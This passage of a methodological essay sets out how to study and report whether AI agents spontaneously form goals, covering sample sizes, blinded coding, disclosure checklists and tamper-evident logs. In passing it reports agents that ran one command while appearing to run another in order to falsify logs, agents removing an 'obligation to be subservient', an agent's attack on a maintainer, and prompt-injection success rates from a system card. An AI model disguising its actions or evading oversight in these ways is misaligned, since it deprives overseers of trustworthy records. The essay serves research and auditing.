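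The outside investigation came closest to having a full record like the one Terrace made of Nim. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research access to transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) explains that the data still missed a small part of the activity, and that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis because there was so much material. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms and allowed only a few days at its offices. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

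OpenAI did not disclose the wiki case because it resembled incidents the company had already shared. That may be a reasonable way to decide what counts as news, but it leaves out the information needed to estimate how often such incidents happen. If a company reports each kind of behaviour only once, readers can't tell whether it happened twice or ten thousand times.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which cases the company will report and what each report will contain. This is a clear improvement on deciding case by case, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a process for raising such cases internally. But the framework is voluntary. The press also selected from the six reports. The full headline of *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini,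 2026) singles out a case that involved removing an "obligation to be subservient".

Outsiders had few ways to demand more information. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, later wrote that the company had refused to answer.

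European rules go further, requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the worst within two. The categories in the EU code that OpenAI signed cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into them. OpenAI did file a report on the case, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received it but would not say when.

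## Design a study that can test for goal formation

Company records can show how often agents misbehaved on assigned work, but not what the same agents would take up without an assignment. To find that out, researchers have to run agents without a task and count the projects. To find out whether an aim lies behind a project, they also have to interfere with the project and watch what the agent does. Szeider's 18 runs and the island runs of Cloos and colleagues were mainly about what agents take up. The design below also tests how agents respond to interference.

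### State the claim and define a project

The claim that "agents form goals" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the model, the setups, the behaviour and a comparison. For example, a study could test whether a model takes up projects more often with a persona file than without one, or whether it works around obstacles to its own project more often than obstacles to a project that somebody else wrote into its notes.

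*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that psychology experiments designed for people assume a subject with beliefs, desires and a continuous sense of self, which agents don't obviously have. Borrowing these tests unchanged is therefore risky. The tests here measure visible outcomes, not the mechanisms that produce them, so they can show that an aim guides behaviour but not how.

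Researchers should define "project" before they look at the runs, because almost any long log contains something that fits a definition written afterwards. Cloos and colleagues drew up their list of activities by watching replays, then used it to label the same runs. Szeider's three patterns also came from the runs they describe. This is a reasonable way to start studying unfamiliar behaviour, but testing a claim requires new runs.

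A workable definition might require at least 20 actions over at least two sessions. Those actions would have to change something outside the agent's notes and serve a single goal that the setup doesn't name. The definition should also list what doesn't count, such as tidying folders or writing filler. The researchers can try it on pilot runs and revise it as often as they like, provided they leave those runs out of the results.

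A simpler design has the agent choose from a fixed list of goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses an alchemy game originally made for human players. On each trial, the model picks one of six goals and then chooses ingredients. Its choices are easy to count and compare with people's, but the researchers supplied all six goals, so the game tests how a model selects goals, not whether it forms them.

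### Fix the number of runs and the stopping rule

Suppose the researchers want to tell a 20% rate of projects from a 5% rate. The usual formula for the number of runs per condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, here 12.5%. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is (0.917 + 0.383)² / 0.0225, or about 75 runs per condition. Fisher's exact test, a safer choice when counts are small, raises this to about 88.

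| Aim of the study | Runs |
|---|---|
| Tell 20% from 5% | 75 per condition |
| Tell 20% from 10% | 199 per condition |
| Show that a rate is below 1%, if no case appears | 299 |
| Show that a rate is below 1%, if one case appears | 473 |

The last two rows use 95% confidence, and the figure of 299 comes from the bound for zero cases given earlier. Small studies give much weaker evidence that agents never do something. Szeider reports that no agent in 18 runs asked for more capabilities. By the same calculation, the average rate across the six models could still be as high as 15%, and the rate for any one model, which had only three runs, could be as high as 63%.

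The researchers also need to decide when each run ends and how to count runs that crash. They could count every crashed run as having no project, or replace only those that crash before the agent's first action. Either rule is acceptable if they choose it before they see what the agent was doing.

Researchers who want the option of stopping the whole study early also have to plan for that. Checking the results halfway and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, produces a false positive about 8% of the time. Using a threshold of 2.9% at both checks brings the overall rate back to 5%.

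### Spread the runs over many prompts

The figure of 75 assumes independent runs, but runs that share a prompt tend to resemble one another, as agents in one town do, so the formula for towns applies here too. With 30 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each prompt's runs are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 3.1 independent runs. Ten such prompts are equivalent to about 31.

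| How 300 runs are spread | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 30 runs each | 31 |
| 30 prompts, 10 runs each | 81 |
| 100 prompts, 3 runs each | 188 |
| 300 prompts, 1 run each | 300 |

More runs of the same ten prompts would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 33.

Clustering can be strong in practice. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on tests of the model, describes attacks that hide malicious instructions in what an agent reads while it operates a computer. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, single attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time. If 200 attempts at each of the attacker's goals had been independent, about 58% of the goals would have been achieved at least once. Only 21.43% were, even though the attacking program adapted as it went. The percentages fit a test with 14 goals,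 three of which were achieved. Some goals were evidently much easier than others, and repeating the hard ones added little.

For a study of projects, 40 prompts with three runs each make 120 runs per condition. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, those 120 runs give about as much information as 75 independent runs. The true correlation is unknown, but a pilot could estimate it. Every condition should use the same 40 prompts, so that a prompt that encourages projects raises the count in every condition. This makes 75 a cautious figure for comparing conditions, though not for estimating the overall rate.

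The study should also vary the environments. If a model builds on an island of loose cubes, writes reports in a folder of records and preaches on a forum, much of each project probably came from the environment. Even three environments are too few to establish what the model does in environments generally, however many runs each contains.

### Include runs without a persona and with permission to stop

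The study should vary two features of the setup. The first is whether the agent has a persona file, since many of these files include instructions to be curious or have opinions. The second is whether the agent receives an automatic message to continue or has a command that lets it end the run. Combining the two gives four conditions.

Letting the models stop can greatly change the result. For Claude Opus 4's 2025 system card, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". When the conversations had to run for 30 turns, most pairs moved from philosophy to cosmic unity, and some ended in emoji and silence. When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before any of this happened.

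Projects that appear only when an agent can't stop may just be a way of filling the time. That explanation becomes much weaker if projects also appear when stopping is easy.

Four conditions of 120 runs each make 480 runs. At roughly $6 an hour, the rate implied by the island study's costs, one-hour runs would cost about $2,900 and 30-hour runs about $86,000. A study on a small budget therefore has to choose between many short runs, which give a good estimate of how often projects start, and a few long ones, which show how projects develop.

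### Register the plan

Researchers should publish the plan before the main runs start. In Vaccaro's template for experiments with agents, they specify the exact model version, the generation settings, the limits on retries, and the full text of every prompt. They also specify how they will analyze the data, including which responses they will exclude, which test they will run, and, if a language model judges the results, that model's version and prompt. They must confirm that they haven't begun collecting data.

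A plan can still allow for changes, as long as the researchers set the rule for each change before they see the results. One of Vaccaro's examples is a rule that if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, the researchers will lengthen the context by 500 tokens. Similarly, a study of projects could double the length of each run if fewer than 2% of pilot runs contain a project.

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a setup that works, so preregistration matters more. Both points have some force, because a researcher can easily see the results before registering. Researchers could mostly prevent this by registering a plan before a model is released and then running the experiment on that model.

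Another objection is that any single prompt is arbitrary. Vaccaro's answer is to register a set of prompts and models, with a rule for combining the results, and to report every result. The 40 prompts above would serve this purpose.

### Code every run without knowing its condition

Coders then have to decide which runs contain a project. If they know that a run had a "curious" persona, they may read more purpose into it, so they should see all the runs in random order, without the model's name, the persona file or the condition. Any lines in which an agent quotes its persona must also be removed. After coding, the coders can be asked to guess each run's condition. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

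At least two people should code the same sample independently. When projects are rare, percent agreement overstates the coders' reliability. Suppose two coders each find projects in 20 of 200 runs and agree on 180 runs. Their agreement is 90%, but they both found a project in only 10 of the 30 runs that at least one of them marked. Coders who each marked 20 runs at random would agree on 82% of runs on average. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

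Coding errors also increase the number of runs a study needs. If coders find 90% of real projects but wrongly mark 5% of the other runs as projects, true rates of 20% and 5% will look like 22% and 9%. The study then needs about 126 runs per condition to tell the two rates apart, instead of 75.

Language models can read far more transcripts than people can, but different models may apply different standards. Szeider had six models rate the same 18 histories for signs of experience on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model took over an agent's conversation and rated itself as though the history were its own. The models' ratings correlated at only 0.23. GPT-5 gave an average of 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 6.9, a gap about as large as that between the lowest-rated and highest-rated histories (2.5 and 7.1 on average). Judges should agree more about projects, because it is much easier to judge whether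 an agent built a tower than whether it shows signs of experience. Even so, the results of a study that used only one of these models would have depended on the choice of model as much as on the agents' behaviour.

Cloos and colleagues took several precautions when they compared three Claude models for signs of play. They removed model names from the transcripts, put the runs in random order and gave the judge worked examples for scores of 0, 50 and 100. Only actions with an observable result could establish an episode. Speech and notes could help to interpret an action but couldn't raise its score. However, the judge was also a Claude model and might give higher scores to behaviour or phrasing like its own. A second judge from another company would help to check this.

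It is sensible to have a language model screen every run and have people check all the positives and a random sample of the negatives. Checking the positives matters most when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of runs show the behaviour and the model wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about six of the nine positives in 300 runs will be false.

### Learn from the rates in system cards

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 are an early example of reporting a rate from a sample instead of a favourite transcript. The 2025 card analyses 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model. It reports that the copies turned to consciousness or their own existence in 90–100% of interactions, and that the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript. In automated safety tests, where Opus 4 had a task or role, it reached the "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. The card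 doesn't give the number of interactions alongside the 13% figure, so a reader can't calculate its margin of error.

The card's emoji counts show why the share of runs containing a behavior is more useful than its average count per run. Only 16.5% of transcripts contained the spiral emoji. One of them contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the total, which raised the average to 15 per transcript and made the habit look common.

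Anthropic repeated the test for the Mythos Preview card. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of that section, Anthropic ran 200 conversations with each of seven models and varied the wording of the opening instruction. Consciousness was the most common topic for Opus 4, at about 35%. The earlier figure for the same model was 90–100%, but it counted any conversation that went into consciousness, self-awareness or the model's existence, while the newer one seems to count only each conversation's main topic. The prompts also differed. Rates from two studies can be compared only if both studies used the same coding rules.

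The summary also reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a circular discussion of being unable to finish. With 200 independent conversations, the margin of error is about seven points. Exchanges dwindled to single emoji in 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two models were equally prone to it. The uncertainty is greater if some opening instructions favoured certain endings.

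Anthropic prints such margins beside many of the other rates in the Mythos Preview card. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time (± 7 points), against 64% (± 14) for Opus 4.6. The table on political evenhandedness has no margins. For attacks on agents that use a web browser, Anthropic counts environments instead of attempts, which is a sound way to avoid treating repeated attempts as independent. In one of 148 environments, at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

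These are rates of behaviour, however, and even a rate of 100% would not show that a model was pursuing an aim.

### Interfere with the project

Once an agent's behaviour meets the definition of a project, the researchers can save its files and surroundings and start several copies from that point. (The island's software can save and resume both worlds and agents.) Some copies continue unchanged, and others face one of the following tests.

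| Test | What the researchers do | Rival explanation it addresses | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context reset | Clear the conversation but keep the files | The model was just continuing the text in front of it | The notes may act as an instruction |
| Reworded setup | Change the wording, or suggest another subject | A phrase in the prompt supplied the project | The model may do this everywhere out of habit |
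| Obstacle | Block the usual route but leave a harder one | The agent was repeating a routine | The agent may tackle any obstacle it meets |
| Cost | Charge for the project, or offer something else to do | The agent had nothing better to do | The agent may ignore costs in general |
| No narration | Judge the aim from actions alone | The agent was only telling a story | A performance can include actions |

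The context reset is the easiest test to misread, because notes can keep a project going without any aim. After a reset, an agent that reads its notes is in the same position as a new copy given the same notes. On the island, agent 12 started each session by reviewing a list of its earlier drawings, then drew something that wasn't on it. The list is enough to explain why it kept drawing.

A planted project can show how much an agent's notes contribute to its persistence. The researchers write a project that the model didn't choose, matching the style and length of the agents' own notes, and put it into other agents' notes. If agents pursue planted projects as persistently as their own, their persistence comes from following notes. The agent's choice to write the original note would still need explaining, but its later persistence would add no evidence of an aim. If agents drop the planted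 projects and keep their own, the notes alone can't explain the difference. The model might find some kinds of project easier to continue, so the planted projects should be about as difficult as the agents' own.

Obstacles are more informative, because an agent with a goal should change its method and keep pursuing the goal. Cloos and colleagues ran a test of this kind with an assigned goal. They removed from agent 1's notes every mention of jumping before a throw, then told it to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing. It still succeeded, but took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds. The same deletion improved its performance at moving many objects onto the Spire, apparently because the agent went back to placing them by hand. Losing a technique doesn't always make an agent worse, so researchers should predict before the test which actions would serve the goal.

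*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent navigating a grid. The agent's performance depended on the route's difficulty and varied little when irrelevant features changed, as one would expect if a goal guided it. But objects that only looked like goals also drew it off course. A study of spontaneous projects should include such decoys and put some obstacles in places unrelated to the project.

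The same study found information inside the model about where the agent and the goal were. Altering that information in simple ways didn't reliably change the agent's behaviour. Evidence from inside a model can support the behavioural tests but can't yet replace them.

To test how much the agent will give up for its project, the researchers might let it choose between the project, another activity and stopping, and then raise the share of its remaining actions that the project uses up. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4's preferences. It offered the model pairs of tasks, including options such as "Do nothing", and used the average rating of those options as a zero point. An agent that keeps choosing its project when it could stop without using any actions gives better evidence of a goal than one that only says it cares about the project.

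Hiding an agent's text from coders most affects the detection of projects made of words. Coders could still recognise a heart made of cubes, but they couldn't tell that it is a memorial. They could detect a religion that consists of posts only if its rules affected other behaviour, such as by forbidding tool calls on a Sabbath. The researchers can also tell some agents to act without commentary. That may make a model worse at planning, so agents with assigned goals should work under the same restriction.

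The study needs two more groups to check whether the tests work. Agents in one group are assigned a project, and agents in the other are told to play a character who has one. If agents with assigned projects often fail, the tests are too strict to detect an aim reliably. If the role-players pass as often as the agents with assigned projects, a pass shows that an aim is guiding behaviour, but not whether the agent is playing a character.

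Even a lively set of projects may fail these tests. Cloos and colleagues scored four signs of play, including how lightly an agent held its goals. In their example for the top score, a subject sets out to build a tower and turns it into a bridge. That may be excellent play, but it is nearly the opposite of keeping a goal despite obstacles and sacrifices.

The number of histories limits the statistical power of this part of the study, because copies of one agent share the same history. Suppose agents work around an obstacle to their own project 60% of the time and around an obstacle to a planted one 30% of the time. Detecting that difference at 80% power takes about 42 histories in each group. If 20% of runs produce a project, 210 runs will yield 42 histories with a project on average, but if 5% do, it will take 840 runs.

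### Turn an anecdote into a hypothesis

A striking story is a good source of hypotheses, but the run it came from can't also be used to test them. Vaccaro recommends reporting an unexpected pattern as exploratory and then confirming it in a separate preregistered study.

Agent 9 built a heart in memory of its lost ring, possibly because losing an object makes an agent more likely to build something. To test this, the program could remove the ring at a fixed time in a randomly chosen half of new runs and leave it in place in the others. Coders who saw only the positions of the remaining objects would then count new constructions in the next half hour. If both groups built equally often, the loss probably influenced what agent 9 called the heart but didn't cause it to build one.

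The new study should allow for a smaller effect than the story suggests. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Only 36% of the repeats found significant results, compared with 97% of the originals, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. If the first runs suggested rates of 20% and 5%, halving the difference gives 12.5% and 5%, so the study needs about 222 runs per condition instead of 75.

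The bliss state was a surprise of this kind. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalls setting up a batch of open-ended conversations to sort by topic and mood, then spending a "surreal night" reading them and finding that nearly all followed the same course. Later tests on new conversations confirmed the pattern, but only in particular models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss, while none did in the tested models from version 4.5 onwards.

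## Disclose the study and grade the report

A good design helps readers only if they can see what the researchers did. Scott Shambaugh had to infer from GitHub timestamps what a session transcript could have settled. Only Andy Ayrey can know how many of Truth Terminal's drafts its followers never saw. Anyone who wants a report of a spontaneous project to count as evidence should publish the following.

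| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The number of runs started, crashed, stopped early and excluded, with reasons | A striking run may be one of three or one of three thousand |
| Every setup file in full, as it stood at the start and at the end | One line can supply a project, and agents can rewrite or delete their own files |
| Every message, edit and approval from the operator, with times | A five-word reply can start a project or change its direction |
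| The exact versions of the model and the agent software, and their settings | "Default settings" can mean something different a month later |
| Full logs of all runs, including the dull ones | Outsiders can check the excerpts and count the projects again |
| The rule for choosing excerpts, and the run and hour of each one | Favourites and random picks support different conclusions |
| Any money, product or publicity that depends on the story | Readers can decide how much checking the other items need |

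Szeider lists each model's version date, temperature and token limit, but the printed system prompt has a placeholder where the tool instructions belong. A report should include those instructions too, because a tool's description can suggest an activity to the agent.

Cloos and colleagues kept three records of each island run: the state of the world, the session transcript and the agent's own files. When an agent writes in its notes that it has learned to juggle, an outsider can check the record of the world to see whether it ever had the blocks in the air. The researchers also state that no human intervened during a run. Reporting a zero like this explicitly is useful because, if a report doesn't mention operator messages, readers can't tell whether there were none or whether they were left out.

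### Follow every run to its end

Suppose a team starts 120 runs of 30 hours each and reports what happened to all of them.

| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started | 120 |
| Crashed | 9 |
| Stopped by the operator | 14 |
| Completed | 97 |
| Completed with a project | 22 |
| Quoted in the report | 3 |

The rate of projects is 22 of 97 completed runs (22.7%) or 22 of 120 launches (18.3%), depending on the question. Someone about to launch an agent may want to know how often a launch leads to a completed run with a project, and would use 22 of 120 because their run could also crash or be interrupted. A researcher who wants to know what the agent does with its full 30 hours would use 22 of 97, assuming the 23 lost runs would have turned out like the rest.

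That assumption is reasonable for crashes caused by an outage at the model provider, but much less reasonable for the 14 runs that the operator stopped. If the operator stopped them because nothing was happening, they probably belong with the runs that had no project, and the rate among runs that didn't crash is 22 of 111, or 19.8%. If the operator instead stopped them because the agents had begun emailing strangers, all 14 may have contained projects, which would make the rate 36 of 111, or 32.4%.

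If the team gives no reasons for the 23 lost runs, the share of all 120 runs that would have produced a project could be anywhere from 18.3% to 37.5%, depending on how the lost runs would have ended. This range is about as wide as the ordinary margin of error for 22 of the 97 remaining runs, which is roughly 15% to 32%. Starting more runs would reduce the margin of error, but not the uncertainty from lost runs if the team kept losing the same share.

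A reader who saw only the three quotations couldn't work out either rate, because they could come from three runs or from 12,000. The quotations also don't show what a typical project looked like, unless the team explains how it chose them. Suppose half of the 22 projects were lively and half were dull. Three projects picked at random would all be lively only 11% of the time, but an author looking for lively ones could always find three. A team could quote one project drawn at random and one chosen as the most striking, and say which is which.

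The agents on the German wiki provide a real example of a flow count. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) began with 14,591 edits and removed 930 by three accounts flagged as human, which left 3,099 usernames. They then kept only the 1,201 usernames that had written on a page about the timed test, since most of the others were posting links and had no test to pass.

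Leaving out 61% of the names could have changed the results, so the researchers repeated every analysis with all 3,099. One analysis was of where new agents got the words in their usernames. In the smaller group, names on the page an agent was editing had more influence than names in the list of recent edits, with weights of 0.64 and 0.37. With all the names included, the page still had more influence, but the weights were closer, at 0.53 and 0.45.

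### What existing checklists would miss

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of a guideline for reporting randomised trials, first published in 1996. It has 30 items and a diagram that follows participants through the trial. Researchers using it report how many people they assigned to each group, how many they analysed, and every loss or exclusion with its reason. They also define who is included in each analysis. For the 120 agent runs, this would mean stating whether an analysis includes all 120 or only 97. The 2025 version adds items on data sharing, financial conflicts and how the treatment was actually delivered. In an agent study, the delivery item could cover the operator's messages.

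CONSORT also asks for registration, but a report that follows it could still leave out whole agent studies that the operator ran and discarded before registering the reported one. CONSORT also has no item on how authors choose quotations.

There is some evidence that such lists improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They add that this doesn't prove the endorsement was the cause.

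Most stories about agents are closer to medical case reports than to trials. *The CARE reporting checklist* (EQUATOR Network, 2025 edition), the usual checklist for case reports, has 13 items, including a timeline, changes to the treatment with reasons, and both positive and negative follow-up results. A similar timeline for MJ Rathbun would have given the date of each change to its persona file. But no item on the checklist covers how the doctor chose the patient, or from how many. This omission matters more for agents, because a person can keep starting new ones until one does something remarkable, which a doctor can't do with patients.

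A 2026 guide for clinicians, *Writing a Case Report or Case Series*, still recommends CARE. It advises authors to tell the story as if to a colleague who has never met the patient, without including every detail. That is good advice for a teaching case, but a story about an agent told this way may omit the instruction that explains the behaviour.

The *PROCESS 2025 Guideline Checklist*, for groups of surgical cases, comes closer to what agent reports need. Authors state whether they took consecutive patients and whether they selected them by outcome. Someone who collected Moltbook screenshots because they were strange would have to disclose selection by outcome. However, authors fill in the form with page numbers. In one completed copy, the entry for patient selection is "4", so a reader has to turn to page 4 to see whether the authors covered the point.

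*Revised Surgical CAse REport (SCARE) Guideline* (Kerwan, Al-Jabir and colleagues, 2025) adds a section on AI to the guideline for reporting single surgical cases. Authors who used AI should give the model version, relevant settings and exact prompts, state whether they edited or discarded any output, and supply version-controlled logs where possible. The item on prompts and logs had the least support of the new items, with 34 of 46 expert panel members (74%) backing it against a threshold of 70%. The guideline treats AI as the author's tool, not as the subject of the report. Ayrey could comply with the item on discarded output by stating that he rejects some drafts, without saying how many.

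Checklists for agent evaluations cover logs better, but many assume that the agent has a task. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) covers 102 evaluations, of which only 20 released full step-by-step records. It recommends counting safe stops separately from failures, which 58 of the evaluations did not do. Separate counts would be useful for task-free agents, which might choose to stop. The paper's list for incident reports includes the number of agents and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. OpenAI left several of these out of its statement on the wiki. Other items on the list concern whether the agent stayed within its authorised task, so they don't apply to an agent that had none.

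*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) proposes a checklist for systems that carry out scientific research. Of the 24 systems it examined, 88% came with a statement of where humans could step in, but only 38% came with random seeds or records of the run. The statements are useful, but they don't record what people did at those points.

Before a study, researchers following *Evaluation Cards* (2026) register which results they will report. They then keep complete logs, including failures and retries, so that an outsider could reconstruct the run. A team studying spontaneous projects would also need to register its definition of a project and its rule for quotations.

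*Transect* (2026) describes a tool that organises long transcripts into tables, including one that lists each human input and the turn at which it occurred. A reviewer could use this table to check quickly whether a message came just before a project began. The tool can't recover a transcript that the operator deleted, or an instruction that never entered the transcript. Researchers should also keep the original transcripts, because the exported tables aren't enough to regenerate the analysis.

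### Private data, cost and misuse

The log of an agent that manages someone's email will contain that person's emails. The operator can replace names with consistent labels, such as "Person 3", and mark each longer cut with its length and the reason. The sender, time and type of every entry should stay visible so that readers can see whether a human message came before the project. If the operator deletes passages without marking them, readers may think nothing happened during the gap.

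Readers should also know who controlled the redaction. In the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. According to Redwood Research, the company agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, so readers know that OpenAI may have made cuts. Outside investigators can also ask for data that the public doesn't see. METR explains that OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data.

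Some of the most useful disclosures take almost no work. An operator can count runs as they start, and a setup is often only a few pages of text. Logs take more work, mainly because of redaction, but they don't have to take up much storage. Willison converted the released data on the German wiki into a 68-megabyte database. A team that can't clean all 120 logs could publish the counts, the setup, the three quoted runs and ten others drawn at random. Readers could check less than with the full logs, but far more than with the quotations alone.

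Logs can also contain passwords, working attacks or dangerous instructions. An operator can remove these from the public version and let a few trusted researchers inspect the original. Even a persona file could help somebody build an abusive agent, although MJ Rathbun's would not be hard to write from scratch. The risk of misuse can justify restricting particular passages, but it rarely justifies withholding the number of runs or the rule for choosing excerpts.

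### Make a disclosure hard to fake

An operator willing to stage a religion could also invent 97 completed runs. An unverified disclosure still has some value, because an operator who lies might be caught through a colleague, a bill from the model provider or a leaked log. But readers should treat the disclosure as the operator's testimony until somebody else can check it.

Operators can make some kinds of lying harder by committing to a plan before the run. They compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the plan or setup files, and post it on a service that independently records the date. After the study, they publish the files. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and if it matches, the files existed by that date and haven't changed since.

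A matching hash doesn't prove that the operator made only one commitment. An operator could post 69 hashes for 69 single runs, each with a 1% chance of producing a religion, and reveal only a plan that succeeded. The chance that at least one run succeeds is about 50%, the same as without commitments. A public register should therefore link commitments to a verified person and show which ones that person never revealed.

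Hashes can protect logs as well. If every entry contains the hash of the previous one, and the program sends the latest hash to an outside service each hour, nobody can rewrite the entries from hour 8 after hour 9 without leaving a mismatch. This doesn't prevent an operator from writing text that is logged as the agent's while the run is in progress.

Agents can falsify logs too. Redwood Research reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, agents developed ways to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions, all small in scale. The logging program should therefore be somewhere the agent can't change it.

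A third party can keep a copy of the logs or run the agent on its own system. Either protects against later changes to the logs. A third party that runs the agent can also independently record how many runs the operator started on that system and what messages the operator sent. The model provider may have a record of the text it received and returned, which would show whether the model wrote the published words.

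The record of the German wiki is unusually credible because it came from the wiki's server, which the agents' operator didn't control. The wiki's operator helped the researchers recover every edit, including those on deleted pages. Willison's separate copy would make later changes to the released data easier to notice. Still, a server log contains only what reached the server. De Marzo and colleagues point out that nobody logged what the agents read, and the wiki has no record of the prompts that OpenAI gave the agents.

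An auditor can check a sample of the logs instead of reading them all. Suppose the operator falsified 12 of the 120 logs, and an auditor compares 20 logs drawn at random with the provider's records. The chance that the sample includes at least one false log is about 90%. If the operator falsified only the three quoted logs, the chance falls to 42%, so the auditor should always check the quoted runs as well as a random sample.

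In the earlier calculation, a 5% chance that a person had secretly written the striking part of a run reduced a likelihood ratio of 20 to about 4. If hosting and audits cut that chance to 0.5%, the ratio rises to about 14. Verification can therefore add more evidence than another strange transcript would.

### Match the claim to the disclosure

The table shows the strongest of the four claims that a report could support, depending on what it discloses. Each row also requires the disclosures in the rows above it, except the screenshot.

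| What the report discloses | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|
| A screenshot, a post or a retelling | None of the four |
| Logs or independent records that tie the words and actions to a model | An agent did it |
| The complete setup and every operator message, edit and approval | No instruction named it |
| A count of all runs, the rule for excerpts, and results from several setups | The model tends to do it |
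| Registered tests that interfered with the project, with planted and role-played projects for comparison | The agent formed a goal |

A missing item limits the grade even if the report is strong elsewhere. A thousand runs can't make up for an unpublished persona file, because that file may have named the project in every run. Having money or publicity at stake doesn't lower the grade by itself, but it is a good reason to insist on outside verification.

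The grade is only an upper limit. Hopewell and colleagues stress that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing the quality of a trial. This grade doesn't measure a study's quality either, since a team can fully disclose a badly designed study. Good disclosure may also show that the claim is false.

| Case | Strongest claim | What a stronger claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Island study | The model tends to do it, for Claude Opus 4.7 on this island | Other environments, a count of the early runs, and interference with the agents' own projects |
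| Szeider's study | No instruction named it | More runs, under prompts that suggest other subjects |
| Emergence AI towns | At most, no instruction named it, and only with complete roles, rules and messages | Several towns under each condition |
| Truth Terminal | An agent did it, for the wording only and on Ayrey's word | The prompts and the rejected drafts |
| MJ Rathbun | An agent did it | The session transcript from before the attack |
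| Moltbook | None of the four, for most viral posts | The owners' logs and prompts |
| German wiki | An agent did it | The test prompts and the number of runs that never used the wiki |

The island study's grade is slightly generous. A strict reader would lower it one row, because the early runs have no count and every agent lived on the same island. But the study includes a second setup, without the persona file.

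The German wiki might deserve a higher grade. De Marzo and colleagues write that nobody asked the agents to cooperate, and if the test prompts confirmed this, the case would move up a row. A rate would be harder to establish because the agents copied one another, so their choices weren't independent. A page with a fifth of the recent edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing where to write next. Only 6% of the words and abbreviations in their usernames had not appeared in an earlier name.
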